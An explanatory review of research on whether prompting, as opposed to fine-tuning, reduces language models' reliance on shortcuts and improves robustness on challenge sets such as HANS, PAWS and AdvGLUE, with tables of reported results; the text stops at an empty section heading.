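# Can prompting alone make a language model rely less on shortcuts and hold up better under distribution shift?

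## What shortcuts, distribution shift and prompting are

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. People use such models to answer questions, sort documents and draw conclusions from text. A model can do these tasks correctly for a bad reason, such as using a shortcut. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on familiar data because some feature of the input, called the cue, happens to go with the right answer. The rule fails on data where the cue no longer goes with the right answer.

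Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Most remedies for shortcuts change these weights, while prompting changes only the input text. Researchers began to ask in earnest around 2022 how far prompting alone can keep a model from relying on shortcuts.

### Right answers by the wrong rule

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The hypothesis "The actor encouraged the lawyer" follows from "The lawyer was encouraged by the actor" but not from "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer", although both premises contain the same words. A system that answers "follows" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis gets the first pair right and the second wrong. Anyone who saw only the first answer would think the system could interpret passive sentences.

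McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, call this rule the lexical overlap heuristic, and they built a test set named HANS around pairs on which it fails. They also showed why a model would learn it. In the training part of MNLI, a standard collection of crowd-written sentence pairs, they counted 2,158 pairs that support the rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right about 89% of the time where it applies. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"). A model can handle those with a second shortcut, that such a negation means contradiction, and keep the overlap rule for everything else. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, suspect that the cue came from the crowd workers, because reusing the premise's words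 is the easiest way to write a sentence that follows from it.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines a correlation as spurious when it links the answer to a feature of the input that isn't relevant to the task. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on a spurious correlation. The paper's running example is a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds by looking at the background. Water goes with waterbirds in the world as well as in the dataset, while a photographer's signature that appeared only on the waterbird pictures would be an accident of data collection, but a model could use either cue. The literature also calls this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse who seemed to understand human language but was in fact reading his questioners' faces.

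Which features are relevant depends on the task. If the task were to sort the birds by habitat, the background would be the right feature to use. A classifier's training data consists of pictures and labels and doesn't specify which features should matter. Steinmann and colleagues list this vagueness among the reasons models learn shortcuts. A prompt can specify the relevant features, which is one reason prompting might help.

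### Where the cue comes from

Some cues come from the training data. In their survey of the problem in large models, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) use "instinctive shortcuts" to mean preferences that a model has before it processes any examples in the prompt. One of their cases is GPT-4 (2023) decoding shift ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded at least 50% of messages for the common shifts of 1, 3 and 13, but under 3% for every other shift. The cause of that pattern is in the model's weights, which a prompt cannot change. At most, a prompt can get the model to use a different procedure that its weights already support, such as working through the alphabet letter by letter.

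Demonstrations, the solved examples that a user places in a prompt, can carry cues of their own. If every demonstration that mentions flowers has the label "positive", a model may label a gloomy sentence about flowers positive too. Song and colleagues call this an acquired shortcut. A planted cue is one that experimenters insert on purpose so that they can tell when a model follows it. Because the prompt causes the problem, editing the prompt can remove it. In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) gave a version of GPT-3 sixteen demonstrations of how to work out whom a pronoun refers to. When some demonstrations fitted a gender stereotype and others went against it, accuracy on the harder test sentences was 8.1 points higher where the answer fitted the stereotype than where it didn't. When all sixteen fitted the stereotype, the difference was 51.0 points.

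Among fine-tuned models of the BERT generation (2018 to 2020), larger ones tended to generalise better, but Song and colleagues report that larger models are often more prone to shortcuts in prompts. They offer the plausible explanation that a model that is better at picking up new patterns from demonstrations is also better at picking up bad ones.

The cue can be in the question itself, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B, the position of an option in a list, or words that a passage and a question share. The model learns to use such cues in training, so this case overlaps with the instinctive kind. But because the cue is in the prompt, an instruction can point it out or an editor can remove it, as long as someone knows what it is. Some cues can't be edited out, because removing them would also remove the problem, as with the shared words in the actor-and-lawyer pair.

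### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on or shown and the data it is tested on. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) defines it using the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and right answers Y. A test is in-distribution if its data has the same P(X, Y) as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Many kinds of difference fit this definition, and Si and colleagues group the ones that matter for language models into three categories.

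Domain shift is a change in the subject or source of the text. For example, a model learns to answer questions about encyclopedia articles and is then tested on questions about medical papers. The task is the same and the old cues may still work, but the vocabulary and style are new.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that someone chooses because it causes an error, even though the right answer stays the same. Examples include swapping in synonyms and adding a distracting sentence. Suppose an attacker adds "My brother hated the car park" to a film review that ends "I would gladly see it again". The review is as favourable as before, but a classifier that relies on the word "hated" now labels it negative. Si and colleagues also classify contrast sets as perturbations. These are small edits by experts that do change the right answer, so they test whether a model detects a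 difference that matters, which is nearly the opposite skill.

When a spurious correlation breaks, the cue is still present but no longer goes with the answer. Suppose a model learns to spot duplicate questions from data in which duplicates share most of their words. "Which trains run from Paris to Lyon?" and "Which trains run from Lyon to Paris?" contain the same words but are not duplicates, so a model that relies on word overlap would misclassify them. This shift requires no change of topic and tests for a shortcut most directly, whereas a failure under domain shift may only mean that the model does not know the medical terms.

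*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) includes a clean test of whether a model relies on a shortcut. The task is to turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary of the sentence, while the shortcut moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Both rules give the right output on every demonstration. Only the correct rule does so on the out-of-distribution items, such as "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", where the first auxiliary belongs to the clause about the newt. A model that relies on the shortcut alone scores 100% on items like the demonstrations and 0% on the out-of-distribution items.

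In that design, "out-of-distribution" means unlike the demonstrations. Studies of prompted models usually have to define it this way, because nobody outside the companies that make the models knows exactly what was in the training data. Mueller and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out that the training data included their own test items.

### What counts as prompting alone

Prompting alone means changing the text a model receives but not its weights. The text may hold an instruction, a fuller description of the task, background passages or demonstrations. Zero-shot prompting uses no demonstrations, and few-shot prompting uses a few, typically eight or sixteen in the early studies. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model picks up a task from demonstrations in the prompt. Step-by-step prompting, also called chain-of-thought prompting, asks the model to write out its reasoning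 before the answer, in the hope of getting a deliberate answer rather than a fast one. The request can be a plain sentence, or the demonstrations can include worked reasoning. For example, Mueller and colleagues wrote demonstrations that identify the main subject and the main verb phrase before giving the question.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights for a task. In prompt-based fine-tuning, the experimenter first rewrites each item as a text with a gap. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, wrote each inference problem as the premise, a question mark, a blank and the hypothesis, and read "yes" in the blank as "follows" and "no" as "contradicts". Using this format without further training is zero-shot prompting. They then trained RoBERTa-large on 16 to 512 such items per label, which changed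 its weights, and the more items they used, the more the model relied on word overlap. Results of this kind are therefore evidence about training, not about prompting alone. Prompt tuning doesn't count as prompting here either, because it uses training to find strings of numbers, not text, to place in front of the input.

Reasoning models write long reasoning before they answer because they were trained to, usually by reinforcement learning. Telling such a model to ignore a cue is prompting, but comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one measures a difference in training, even if both receive the same prompt.

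### The robustness gap

The usual measure of how much a shift hurts is a subtraction:

robustness gap = in-distribution accuracy − accuracy on the shifted or perturbed test

A small gap can mean that the model is robust, but it can also mean that the model has become worse at the familiar test, as in these invented numbers.

| System | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Robustness gap |
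|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Prompt A | 72 | 70 | 2 |
| Prompt B | 84 | 80 | 4 |

Prompt A has the smallest gap between in-distribution and shifted-test accuracy, but it did not improve accuracy on the shifted test. Its gap shrank by 18 points because in-distribution accuracy fell by 18 points. Prompt B has a gap twice as large, but it did improve accuracy on the shifted test.

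The gap between a model's accuracy on a standard test and on a challenge set can grow mostly because the model gets better at the standard test. Before any fine-tuning, the RoBERTa model of Utama and colleagues scored 49.7% on SNLI, another collection of inference problems, and 64.7% on a matching challenge set, a gap of minus 15 points. After training on 512 examples per label, it scored 88.1% and 50.1%, a gap of 38 points. Of the 53-point increase in the gap, 38.4 points came from the model improving on SNLI and 14.6 from it getting worse on the challenge set.

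Accuracy gaps are also harder to interpret when the tests have different numbers of labels. MNLI has three labels and HANS has two, so a model that guessed at random would score about 33% on MNLI and 50% on HANS, a gap of minus 17 points. An average can hide a shortcut too. On a test where half the hypotheses follow and half do not, a model that always answers "follows" scores 50%, the same as random guessing, even though it applies the shortcut every time. Mueller and colleagues therefore advise reporting accuracy for each label separately. A gap is informative only alongside both accuracies, and alongside the accuracy for each label where the cue favours one answer.

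### The question when prompting replaced fine-tuning

The survey by Du and colleagues, first released in August 2022 and revised in May 2023, deals mainly with models that are pretrained on general text and then fine-tuned for one task. It traces shortcuts to skewed task datasets, properties of the pretrained model and the fine-tuning process. By the time of the revision, users were moving from fine-tuning to prompting much larger models. The revision distinguishes prompt-based fine-tuning from prompting without fine-tuning. The latter removes task training as a possible source of shortcuts, but the revision leaves its robustness for further investigation.

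One might expect shortcuts to mostly disappear with prompting, because a model that has never trained on MNLI can't have learned from the 2,158 pairs in it that support the shortcut. Si and colleagues reasoned similarly before their experiments. They expected few-shot prompting to suffer less from distribution shift than fine-tuning because it preserves the pretrained weights instead of overwriting them.

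The competing expectation is that pretraining creates its own shortcuts. Ordinary text is full of regularities that hold most of the time, and a model that learns to predict text learns those too. Si and colleagues found that GPT-3 still followed some of the cues in HANS, and they thought pretraining was the most likely cause.

The hopeful argument also assumes that a prompted model has had no task training. That was already doubtful for many models of 2022, because even if users only wrote prompts, the models' makers had fine-tuned them on instructions and labelled examples from many tasks. Song and colleagues cite work that traces some shortcuts to this fine-tuning.

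Both expectations can hold, but for different cues. A model that never trained on a dataset should rely less on habits peculiar to that dataset's crowd workers. Habits common to written language should still influence the model under any method that leaves the pretrained weights unchanged. Whether prompting can reduce that influence depends on whether the weights also contain a better rule and whether a prompt can get the model to use it.

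## Challenge test sets: prompted models against fine-tuned ones

In 2022, Si and colleagues tested whether prompting helps by scoring a prompted GPT-3 on datasets that other researchers had built to make fine-tuned models fail. They used code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 also called Codex or GPT-3.5, because it did best on most tasks in their preliminary trials. Their prompts contained eight demonstrations for reading comprehension and 16 for the other tasks. They drew these at random from the source data, on which the fine-tuned models had trained, and did not choose any to counter a shortcut.

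The experiment mainly compared GPT-3 with BERT and RoBERTa, which had at most 354 million parameters (weights) each and were fine-tuned on the full source datasets. For MNLI, they were trained on about 393,000 labelled pairs, while GPT-3, a much larger model, had only 16 in its prompt. The models therefore differed in both size and amount of task data.

### Five tests that fine-tuned models tend to fail

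*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (2019) covers domain shift in extractive question answering, where the answer is a stretch of words in an accompanying passage. Systems train on six datasets and are tested on six others, which include biomedical questions and questions from textbooks.

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection that includes MNLI, film-review sentiment and duplicate questions. Some methods misspell an important word ("foolish" becomes "fo01ish") or swap in a synonym. Others rearrange the syntax or add a distraction, such as a random web link or the words "and true is true". Automated attacks that fool the model often also make the item's original label wrong or unclear. At least four out of five annotators agreed with the original label on only about 10% of the generated items, so the test set, AdvGLUE,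 depends on heavy human filtering.

For a contrast set of film reviews, an expert might change "a slow film, but the ending saves it" to "a slow film, and the ending sinks it". *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) counts a model as consistent only if it answers every item in the set correctly. Si and colleagues report ordinary accuracy on the edited items, which is a less strict measure.

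HANS targets two narrower rules besides word overlap. Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise implies any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". Under the constituent heuristic, it implies any complete clause inside it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of the three rules, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 30,000 pairs from them. They fine-tuned four models on MNLI, including BERT, and these mostly scored below 10% on the pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer.

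PAWS does something similar for duplicate questions. QQP, a collection of question pairs from Quora, has only about 1,000 pairs whose questions use exactly the same words, and 80% of those are duplicates. A model trained on QQP therefore gains little from using word order. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) wrote a program that swaps words within real questions, kept the results that a language model scored as natural, and had human raters judge each pair. One of the pairs is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". A BERT model fine-tuned on QQP got over 90% right on QQP and 33% on the PAWS pairs made from it.

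Si and colleagues obtained these scores. The MRQA scores are F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. All the others are accuracies.

| Shifted test | RoBERTa, source | RoBERTa, shifted | RoBERTa, gap | GPT-3, source | GPT-3, shifted | GPT-3, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRQA | 81.6 | 62.1 | 19.5 | 79.8 | 77.2 | 2.6 |
| AdvGLUE | 91.7 | 51.7 | 40.0 | 84.2 | 69.3 | 14.9 |
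| Contrast set (BoolQ, yes/no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 15.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 5.5 |
| HANS | 89.1 | 77.1 | 12.0 | 77.6 | 75.3 | 2.3 |
| PAWS | 89.0 | 39.5 | 49.5 | 83.5 | 73.7 | 9.8 |

### A large gain on PAWS and a small gap on HANS

GPT-3 has the smaller gap in every row, but not always for the same reason. It scored 34.2 points higher than RoBERTa on PAWS and only 5.5 points lower on QQP, so most of the reduction in that gap is a real gain on the shifted test.

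About 31% of the Quora-based PAWS pairs are duplicates. If the test portion has the same mix, always answering "duplicate" scores about 31%, and always answering "not duplicate" scores about 69%. RoBERTa's 39.5 is not far from the first figure, which is what a system that relies entirely on word overlap would score. GPT-3 clearly wasn't doing that, but its 73.7 is only about five points above the second figure. Si and colleagues don't break the PAWS score down by label, so it is hard to know how much of GPT-3's score comes from sensitivity to word order and how much from a general tendency to answer "not duplicate".

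They also tested GPT-3 with four demonstrations instead of 16, and it scored 78.2 on QQP and 80.5 on PAWS. Adding twelve more QQP examples raised accuracy on QQP by 5.3 points and lowered it on PAWS by 6.8. The model may have picked up the overlap cue from the extra demonstrations, or it may just have become more likely to answer "duplicate", which would produce the same pattern.

The PAWS gain also depends heavily on the model. Si and colleagues gave 16 demonstrations to text-davinci-001, another GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters), and it scored 72.4 on QQP and 42.4 on PAWS, where fine-tuned RoBERTa did almost as well. The smaller text-curie-001 (6.7 billion) scored 32.1. All three GPT-3 models got the same few-shot prompting, so prompting alone can't explain why code-davinci-002 did so much better.

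GPT-3's small gap between MNLI and HANS accuracy is misleading. The gap is 9.7 points smaller than RoBERTa's, but only because GPT-3 scored 11.5 points lower on MNLI. It also scored 1.8 points lower on HANS, so choosing between the two by the size of the gap would favour the model that makes more mistakes on both tests. GPT-3 scored 3.9 points higher on HANS than BERT, which scored 71.4, but its errors still lean towards the shortcut answer for two of the three rules.

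### How the choice of opponent affects the other results

Part of GPT-3's lead over RoBERTa on AdvGLUE comes from how Wang and colleagues selected the items. They generated attacks against BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, and kept a generated item only if it fooled all three. That makes the test unusually hard for a RoBERTa baseline. Si and colleagues also tested two fine-tuned models that the attacks hadn't targeted. On the attacked items, ALBERT scored 61.6 and DeBERTa 62.1, compared with 51.7 for RoBERTa. GPT-3 scored 69.3, which is nearly 18 points above RoBERTa but about 7 above DeBERTa.

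GPT-3's lead is more than 11 points on film reviews but under one point on MNLI, and both ALBERT and DeBERTa did better than GPT-3 at judging whether a sentence answers a question. The attacks may also still work better on ALBERT and DeBERTa than on a different kind of model, because both are close relatives of BERT.

The contrast sets give clearer evidence because, on two of the three, the prompted and fine-tuned models score almost the same on the original items. On BoolQ, GPT-3 and RoBERTa are within a point of each other on the original items, but GPT-3 is 8.9 points ahead on the edited ones. On film reviews, BERT fell from 93.8 to 84.2, while GPT-3 fell from 94.1 to 93.6. When two models have the same original score, the one that loses less accuracy also scores higher on the edited items, so both measures of robustness favor the same model.

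On MRQA, the table compares GPT-3 with a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on all six source datasets. The best supervised system on the target datasets was a version of T5, another pretrained model, which Google researchers had adapted by prompt tuning on a single source dataset. It scored 71.7, so GPT-3 leads it by 5.5 points, compared with 15.1 over RoBERTa.

### Why demonstrations from the wrong domain worked as well

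Si and colleagues also ran the MRQA targets with demonstrations from each target dataset's own training data. GPT-3's reported average was 77.2 whether the demonstrations came from the source or the target dataset, even though the target ones resemble the test questions more closely. (The six source-prompt scores as printed average 77.9, which would put source demonstrations slightly ahead.) Source demonstrations did better on four of the six datasets, by as much as 3.6 points.

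They suggest as a possible explanation that demonstrations mostly specify the task. Eight solved examples from any of the datasets can make it clear that the answer should be a short phrase from the passage, in a certain format. But eight examples contain very little information about biomedical vocabulary, even if all eight are biomedical. Whatever GPT-3 knew about that vocabulary came from pretraining. On this account, the target questions were unlike the demonstrations but may have resembled some of the model's training data.

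The explanation probably holds only when the demonstrations share no misleading cue. Using 16 demonstrations instead of four changed the PAWS score, and in the pronoun experiment, demonstrations that all fitted a stereotype changed the answers greatly. Random reading-comprehension questions seem unlikely to share a cue that strong.

### Effective robustness

GPT-3 and RoBERTa start from such different scores on MNLI that neither the gap nor the raw HANS score makes for a fair comparison. A measure called effective robustness corrects for the starting point. It is the part of a model's out-of-distribution accuracy that its in-distribution accuracy doesn't predict:

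effective robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy − f(in-distribution accuracy)

Here f is a trend line fitted to a reference group of models, usually ordinary fine-tuned ones. Suppose fine-tuned models that score 90% on the familiar test typically score 70% on the shifted test, and those that score 80% typically score 55%. A prompted model that scores 80% on the familiar test and 60% on the shifted test has a gap of 20 points, the same as the stronger fine-tuned models. But it scores 5 points higher on the shifted test than fine-tuned models with the same familiar-test score typically do, so its effective robustness is +5 points.

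GPT-3's HANS score of 75.3 may look better when compared with that of a fine-tuned model that also scored 77.6 on MNLI, which might do far worse on HANS. A straight line through the BERT and RoBERTa results predicts a HANS score of about 54 at that MNLI level, which would give GPT-3 an effective robustness of about +21. But a line through only two models is weak evidence, and Si and colleagues report no fine-tuned model with an MNLI score near 77.6.

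Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) drew these lines from far more data in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* They fine-tuned models on samples of different sizes from one dataset, tested each model in and out of distribution, and interpolated between the results. This let them compare methods at equal in-distribution accuracy across 14 datasets for natural language inference, sentiment analysis and question answering.

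One of their comparisons used BERT-base with ordinary fine-tuning, prompt-based fine-tuning and zero-shot prompting. They also prompted text-davinci-001 zero-shot. The zero-shot results lay on or below the trend line for prompt-based fine-tuning, rather than above it as hoped. Prompt-based fine-tuning improved average robustness over ordinary fine-tuning, but only when there was little training data. The advantage had disappeared by about 1,000 examples for natural language inference and about 130 for sentiment analysis.

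Avoiding task training did not by itself protect these models. This doesn't refute the PAWS result, because Liu and colleagues tested neither few-shot in-context learning nor code-davinci-002. They also warn that averages hide large differences between datasets. For example, prompt-based fine-tuning on MNLI brought no extra robustness on SNLI, although both are inference datasets.

### Model size and pretraining data

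The GPT-3 models and RoBERTa differ in both pretraining text and size, and either difference could produce some of the lead that Si and colleagues attribute to prompting. Liu and colleagues varied each one separately in fine-tuned models. They compared RoBERTa models pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). More pretraining text raised average effective robustness for inference and sentiment, but not for question answering. Among BERT models of five sizes, larger models were more robust on average only for sentiment. On one film-review test, however, larger models were less robust. After fine-tuning on single-sentence reviews, greater size raised scores on reviews of that kind but did not change scores on reviews of a paragraph or more.

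These models are much smaller than GPT-3, and the results don't show what happens at a thousand times their scale. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) partly address this gap in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*. They object that Si and colleagues compared GPT-3, given a handful of examples, with a model about 500 times smaller that was fine-tuned on a full training set. They argue that the finding holds for those particular models but does not establish that in-context learning is more robust than fine-tuning.

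Their own experiment used OPT, a family of models trained on the same data, at seven sizes from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. At each size, they took 16 examples and either put them in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them, then repeated this with ten different draws. The source data came from MNLI or RTE, a smaller inference dataset, and the shifted test was the word-overlap part of HANS. They dropped MNLI's "neutral" items so that every test had two labels.

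At the same size, fine-tuning was never far behind on HANS and was sometimes well ahead:

| OPT model size | Lead of fine-tuning, examples from RTE | Lead of fine-tuning, examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 12 points | 9 points |
| 13 billion | 11 points | 8 points |
| 30 billion | −2 points | 0 points |

Below 6.7 billion parameters, the two methods were within about three points of each other. In the same results, comparing models of different sizes can lead to the opposite conclusion. With examples from RTE, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model beat the fine-tuned 350-million-parameter model by 9 points, much as GPT-3 beats RoBERTa, but it trailed the fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model by 3 points.

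Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is also ahead at 30 billion parameters. That appears to depend on choosing the best checkpoint from each training run by its HANS score, since the two methods are level in the table above, where they chose checkpoints by accuracy on familiar data. Choosing by HANS score is somewhat realistic, because 50 challenge items were enough to identify the good checkpoints, but someone with 50 such items could also use them to choose a better prompt. Results were similar for a second model family, Pythia, with fine-tuning ahead by 5 to 8 points at three of five sizes and about level at the other two.

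Both methods gave inconsistent results. With MNLI demonstrations, only the largest prompted model did well on HANS, and only in four of the ten draws. It showed hardly any robustness in the other six.

This evidence has no like-for-like comparison for prompting's best result, GPT-3's large gain on QQP and PAWS. Mosbach and colleagues also tried that pair, but most of their prompted OPT models, and 60 of the 70 fine-tuned ones, failed to beat the majority baseline on QQP, the familiar task. That baseline is the score for always giving the most common answer. The study does show that fine-tuning need not make a model brittle. For larger models, more training examples improved accuracy on HANS as well as on familiar data. Utama and colleagues had found the opposite with RoBERTa-large, and Mosbach and colleagues attribute the difference to that model's small size.

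### Test items in the training data, and a test with invented words

The five challenge tests came out between 2019 and 2021, and Si and colleagues ran their experiments in 2022, so some of the test items, or the web pages behind them, may have been in GPT-3's training data. That would raise GPT-3's scores on these tests without making it less reliant on shortcuts. Its score of 75.3 on HANS is too low for a model that had memorised the labels, but partial exposure is hard to rule out. The problem is smaller when researchers prompt and fine-tune the same model, because any leaked items would be in its training data under both methods.

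Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, avoided leaks by writing their facts in nonsense words. One training sentence is "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the test is whether the model then prefers "glon are less dangerous than femp" to the same sentence with "more". They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model, the facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. The prompt held every training document for the small datasets but only one in eight for the largest, because a longer prompt confused the model. Without the facts, the model scored close to chance, which suggests that it couldn't guess the answers from surface features.

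In-context learning did better than fine-tuning on the nonsense reversals, and by a wider margin on syllogisms. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning succeeds on some syllogisms through association alone. After "all X include Y" and "all Y include Z", a model may produce "all X include Z" just because those words go together. That conclusion is valid, but association fails for most other forms of syllogism, such as when "all" becomes "some". This is a shortcut, and the model seems to have relied on it less when the facts were in the prompt.

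The largest difference came on an older dataset about invented celebrities. Its training sentences give a name and then a description, and the test gives the description and asks for the name. Gemini was right nearly every time when the training sentences were in its prompt. After fine-tuning on them, it was almost always wrong, because it chose names it had been trained to predict, regardless of the question.

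In-context learning had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning when the facts formed a connected body of knowledge, covering 110 categories of animals and objects with invented names. Fine-tuning then did better than chance on reversed statements, because other facts could support them. The hardest questions were about categories for which the training text gave only the parent category, and in-context learning helped very little on these.

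Lampinen and colleagues tested a single model and left reasoning models to future work. Their study measures something different from that of Mosbach and colleagues, although the results look opposite. In the OPT experiments, the model has to work out a labelling rule from 16 labelled sentence pairs. A wrong rule, such as word overlap, may fit all 16, whether they are in the prompt or in the training set. In the Gemini experiments, the text states the facts outright, and the model only has to draw a conclusion from them. Prompting has a clearer advantage there because the model can use the statement it needs when it answers.

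Fine-tuning can match prompting if the training data states those conclusions explicitly. Lampinen and colleagues prompted a language model to write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences from the training documents, then fine-tuned Gemini on the enlarged set. The fine-tuned model was about as accurate as the prompted one on the celebrity reversals, and it did better in many of the other tests.

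## Planted cues in the demonstrations

When a prompted model fails on HANS, it is hard to tell whether it learned the shortcut in training or from the demonstrations. Experimenters can isolate the effect of the demonstrations by planting a cue in them. If the cue is a meaningless word or sentence, the model is unlikely to have learned to associate it with any answer in training.

### A sentence that goes with one label

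Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, ran this experiment on two GPT-2 models (2019) and four sizes of OPT (2022). The models had to judge whether film reviews (the SST2 and MR datasets) and product reviews (CR) were positive, and whether social media posts (OLID) were offensive.

Each prompt had four demonstrations. Suppose the cue for the label "positive" is the sentence "This is a shortcut." The experimenters add it to the end of every positive demonstration, so "I laughed all the way home" becomes "I laughed all the way home. This is a shortcut." They then add it to the end of negative test reviews, such as "I wanted my money back". The cue doesn't change the review's sentiment, so a model that relies on it answers "positive" when the correct answer is still "negative". The experimenters measure how far accuracy drops from its level when neither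 the demonstrations nor the test reviews contain the cue.

The other cue was a single common word, which the paper gives as "water" in one place and "movie" in another. Both cues caused large drops in accuracy. GPT2-large fell from 63.46% to 22.01% on MR with the word, and to 10.73% with the sentence. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model must usually have given the label that went with the cue. OPT-13B started at 96.03% on SST2, but lost 20.63 points with the word and 33.72 with the sentence. It was still right about 62% of the time with the sentence, so it followed the review more often than the cue.

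The added text might have lowered accuracy simply by degrading the demonstrations or making the test reviews harder to read. Tang and colleagues tested each possibility separately. When the cue was only in the demonstrations, accuracy changed by less than five points in all but one case, which was an improvement of 6.44 points. When the cue was only in the test items, accuracy changed by less than four points. The large drops appeared only when the cue was in both places, which is good evidence that the models had learned the cue from the prompt.

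In prompts with eight demonstrations, marking one caused a bigger drop than marking all four that had the target label. This is surprising because the other three demonstrations with that label lacked the cue, which should have made the cue look less reliable. Tang and colleagues take the result as a sign that models are very good at spotting rare cues. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from another possibility, which is that the model copies the label of whichever demonstration looks most like the test item, and a lone marked demonstration stands out more.

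The cue had the most effect at the end of the text and the least at a random position, and repeating the word made the drop larger. Adding more demonstrations helped somewhat. The sentence did the most damage with two demonstrations for the three smaller OPT models and with four for OPT-13B. Choosing demonstrations that did well on ordinary validation data did not help, since that data contains nothing that would expose the problem.

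### Whether larger models follow the cue more

Tang and colleagues also conclude that larger models rely more on planted cues. This would be a case of inverse scaling, which *Inverse Scaling* (2023) defines as task performance getting worse as a model gets better at its original training objective. The OPT results only partly support the claim. The table gives the drop in percentage points for each dataset and cue, and the last column gives the mean of the eight drops.

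| Model | SST2, word | SST2, sentence | MR, word | MR, sentence | CR, word | CR, sentence | OLID, word | OLID, sentence | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 5.75 | 21.83 | 16.22 | 17.48 | 7.78 | 49.76 | 5.43 | 29.23 | 19.2 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.82 | 27.36 | 13.65 | 17.39 | 3.77 | 58.56 | 3.45 | 20.22 | 18.2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 8.51 | 23.61 | 12.54 | 20.07 | 5.39 | 49.19 | 11.23 | 25.13 | 19.5 |
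| OPT-13B | 20.63 | 33.72 | 15.57 | 31.15 | 24.39 | 34.58 | 15.17 | 32.18 | 25.9 |

OPT-13B has the largest drop in six of the eight columns, but the three smaller models are about level on average, and no column has a drop that rises at every step in size. With the sentence cue on CR, OPT-2.7B lost 58.56 points and OPT-13B only 34.58. The apparent trend toward larger drops in larger models depends on OPT-13B, so it could reflect something particular to that model.

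The two GPT-2 models differ much more. The word lowered GPT2-large's score by 33.71 points on average over three datasets, and GPT2-base's by only 1.04. But GPT2-base scored between 50% and 53% without any cue, so it had apparently learned almost nothing from the demonstrations. This fits Song and colleagues' explanation that a model has to be able to pick up patterns from a prompt before it can pick up bad ones. We can infer less from it about what happens among models that can all do the task.

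Tang and colleagues claim the same trend for information extraction, but their results go against it. The model had to copy a director's name or a departure date out of a sentence, and OPT-13B lost less accuracy than OPT-1.3B in all four comparisons. In the film task, the demonstrations had a marker on both sides of the director's name, and the test sentences had it around an actor's name instead. With a word as the marker, OPT-13B lost 6.60 points on this task, and OPT-1.3B lost 15.60.

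### Demonstrations that fit two rules

A meaningless sentence can show that a model picks up cues from a prompt, but not which of two ordinary features it would use if both matched the labels. To test this, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used prompts that leave the task ambiguous in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. For example, every review labelled 1 might be a positive film review, and every review labelled 0 a negative restaurant review. The label could then stand for either sentiment or subject.

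They call the two candidate features h1 and h2. In their experiments h1 is the dataset's usual task, such as sentiment or whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, and h2 is an alternative, such as length, a negation word or word overlap. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, eight where both features gave 0 and eight where both gave 1. They then tested the model on 1,200 items where the features disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews. For either feature h,

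h-accuracy = (test items where the model's answer equals h) / (all test items)

If a model agrees with h1 on 900 of the 1,200 items, its h1-accuracy is 75% and its h2-accuracy is 25%. The two always add up to 100%, and 50% means no preference. A high h2-accuracy is a mistake only if the user meant h1, and in this setting the user might have meant h2.

The study compared davinci, the original GPT-3 (2020), with text-davinci-002 (2022), a version further trained to follow written instructions (instruction tuning). Both nearly always relied on a review's sentiment rather than its length or final punctuation mark. Neither showed a clear preference in detecting toxic comments. They differed on tasks with two pieces of text. For natural language inference, davinci's h1-accuracy averaged 31.9%, so it usually relied on the alternative feature, while text-davinci-002 averaged 66.1%. On yes/no questions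 about a passage, the figures were 38.2% and 73.4%.

The two models received identical prompts, so the difference comes from training. Si, Friedman and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks. Its pretraining data was also different, so instruction tuning may not be the only cause.

### Four ways to steer the choice

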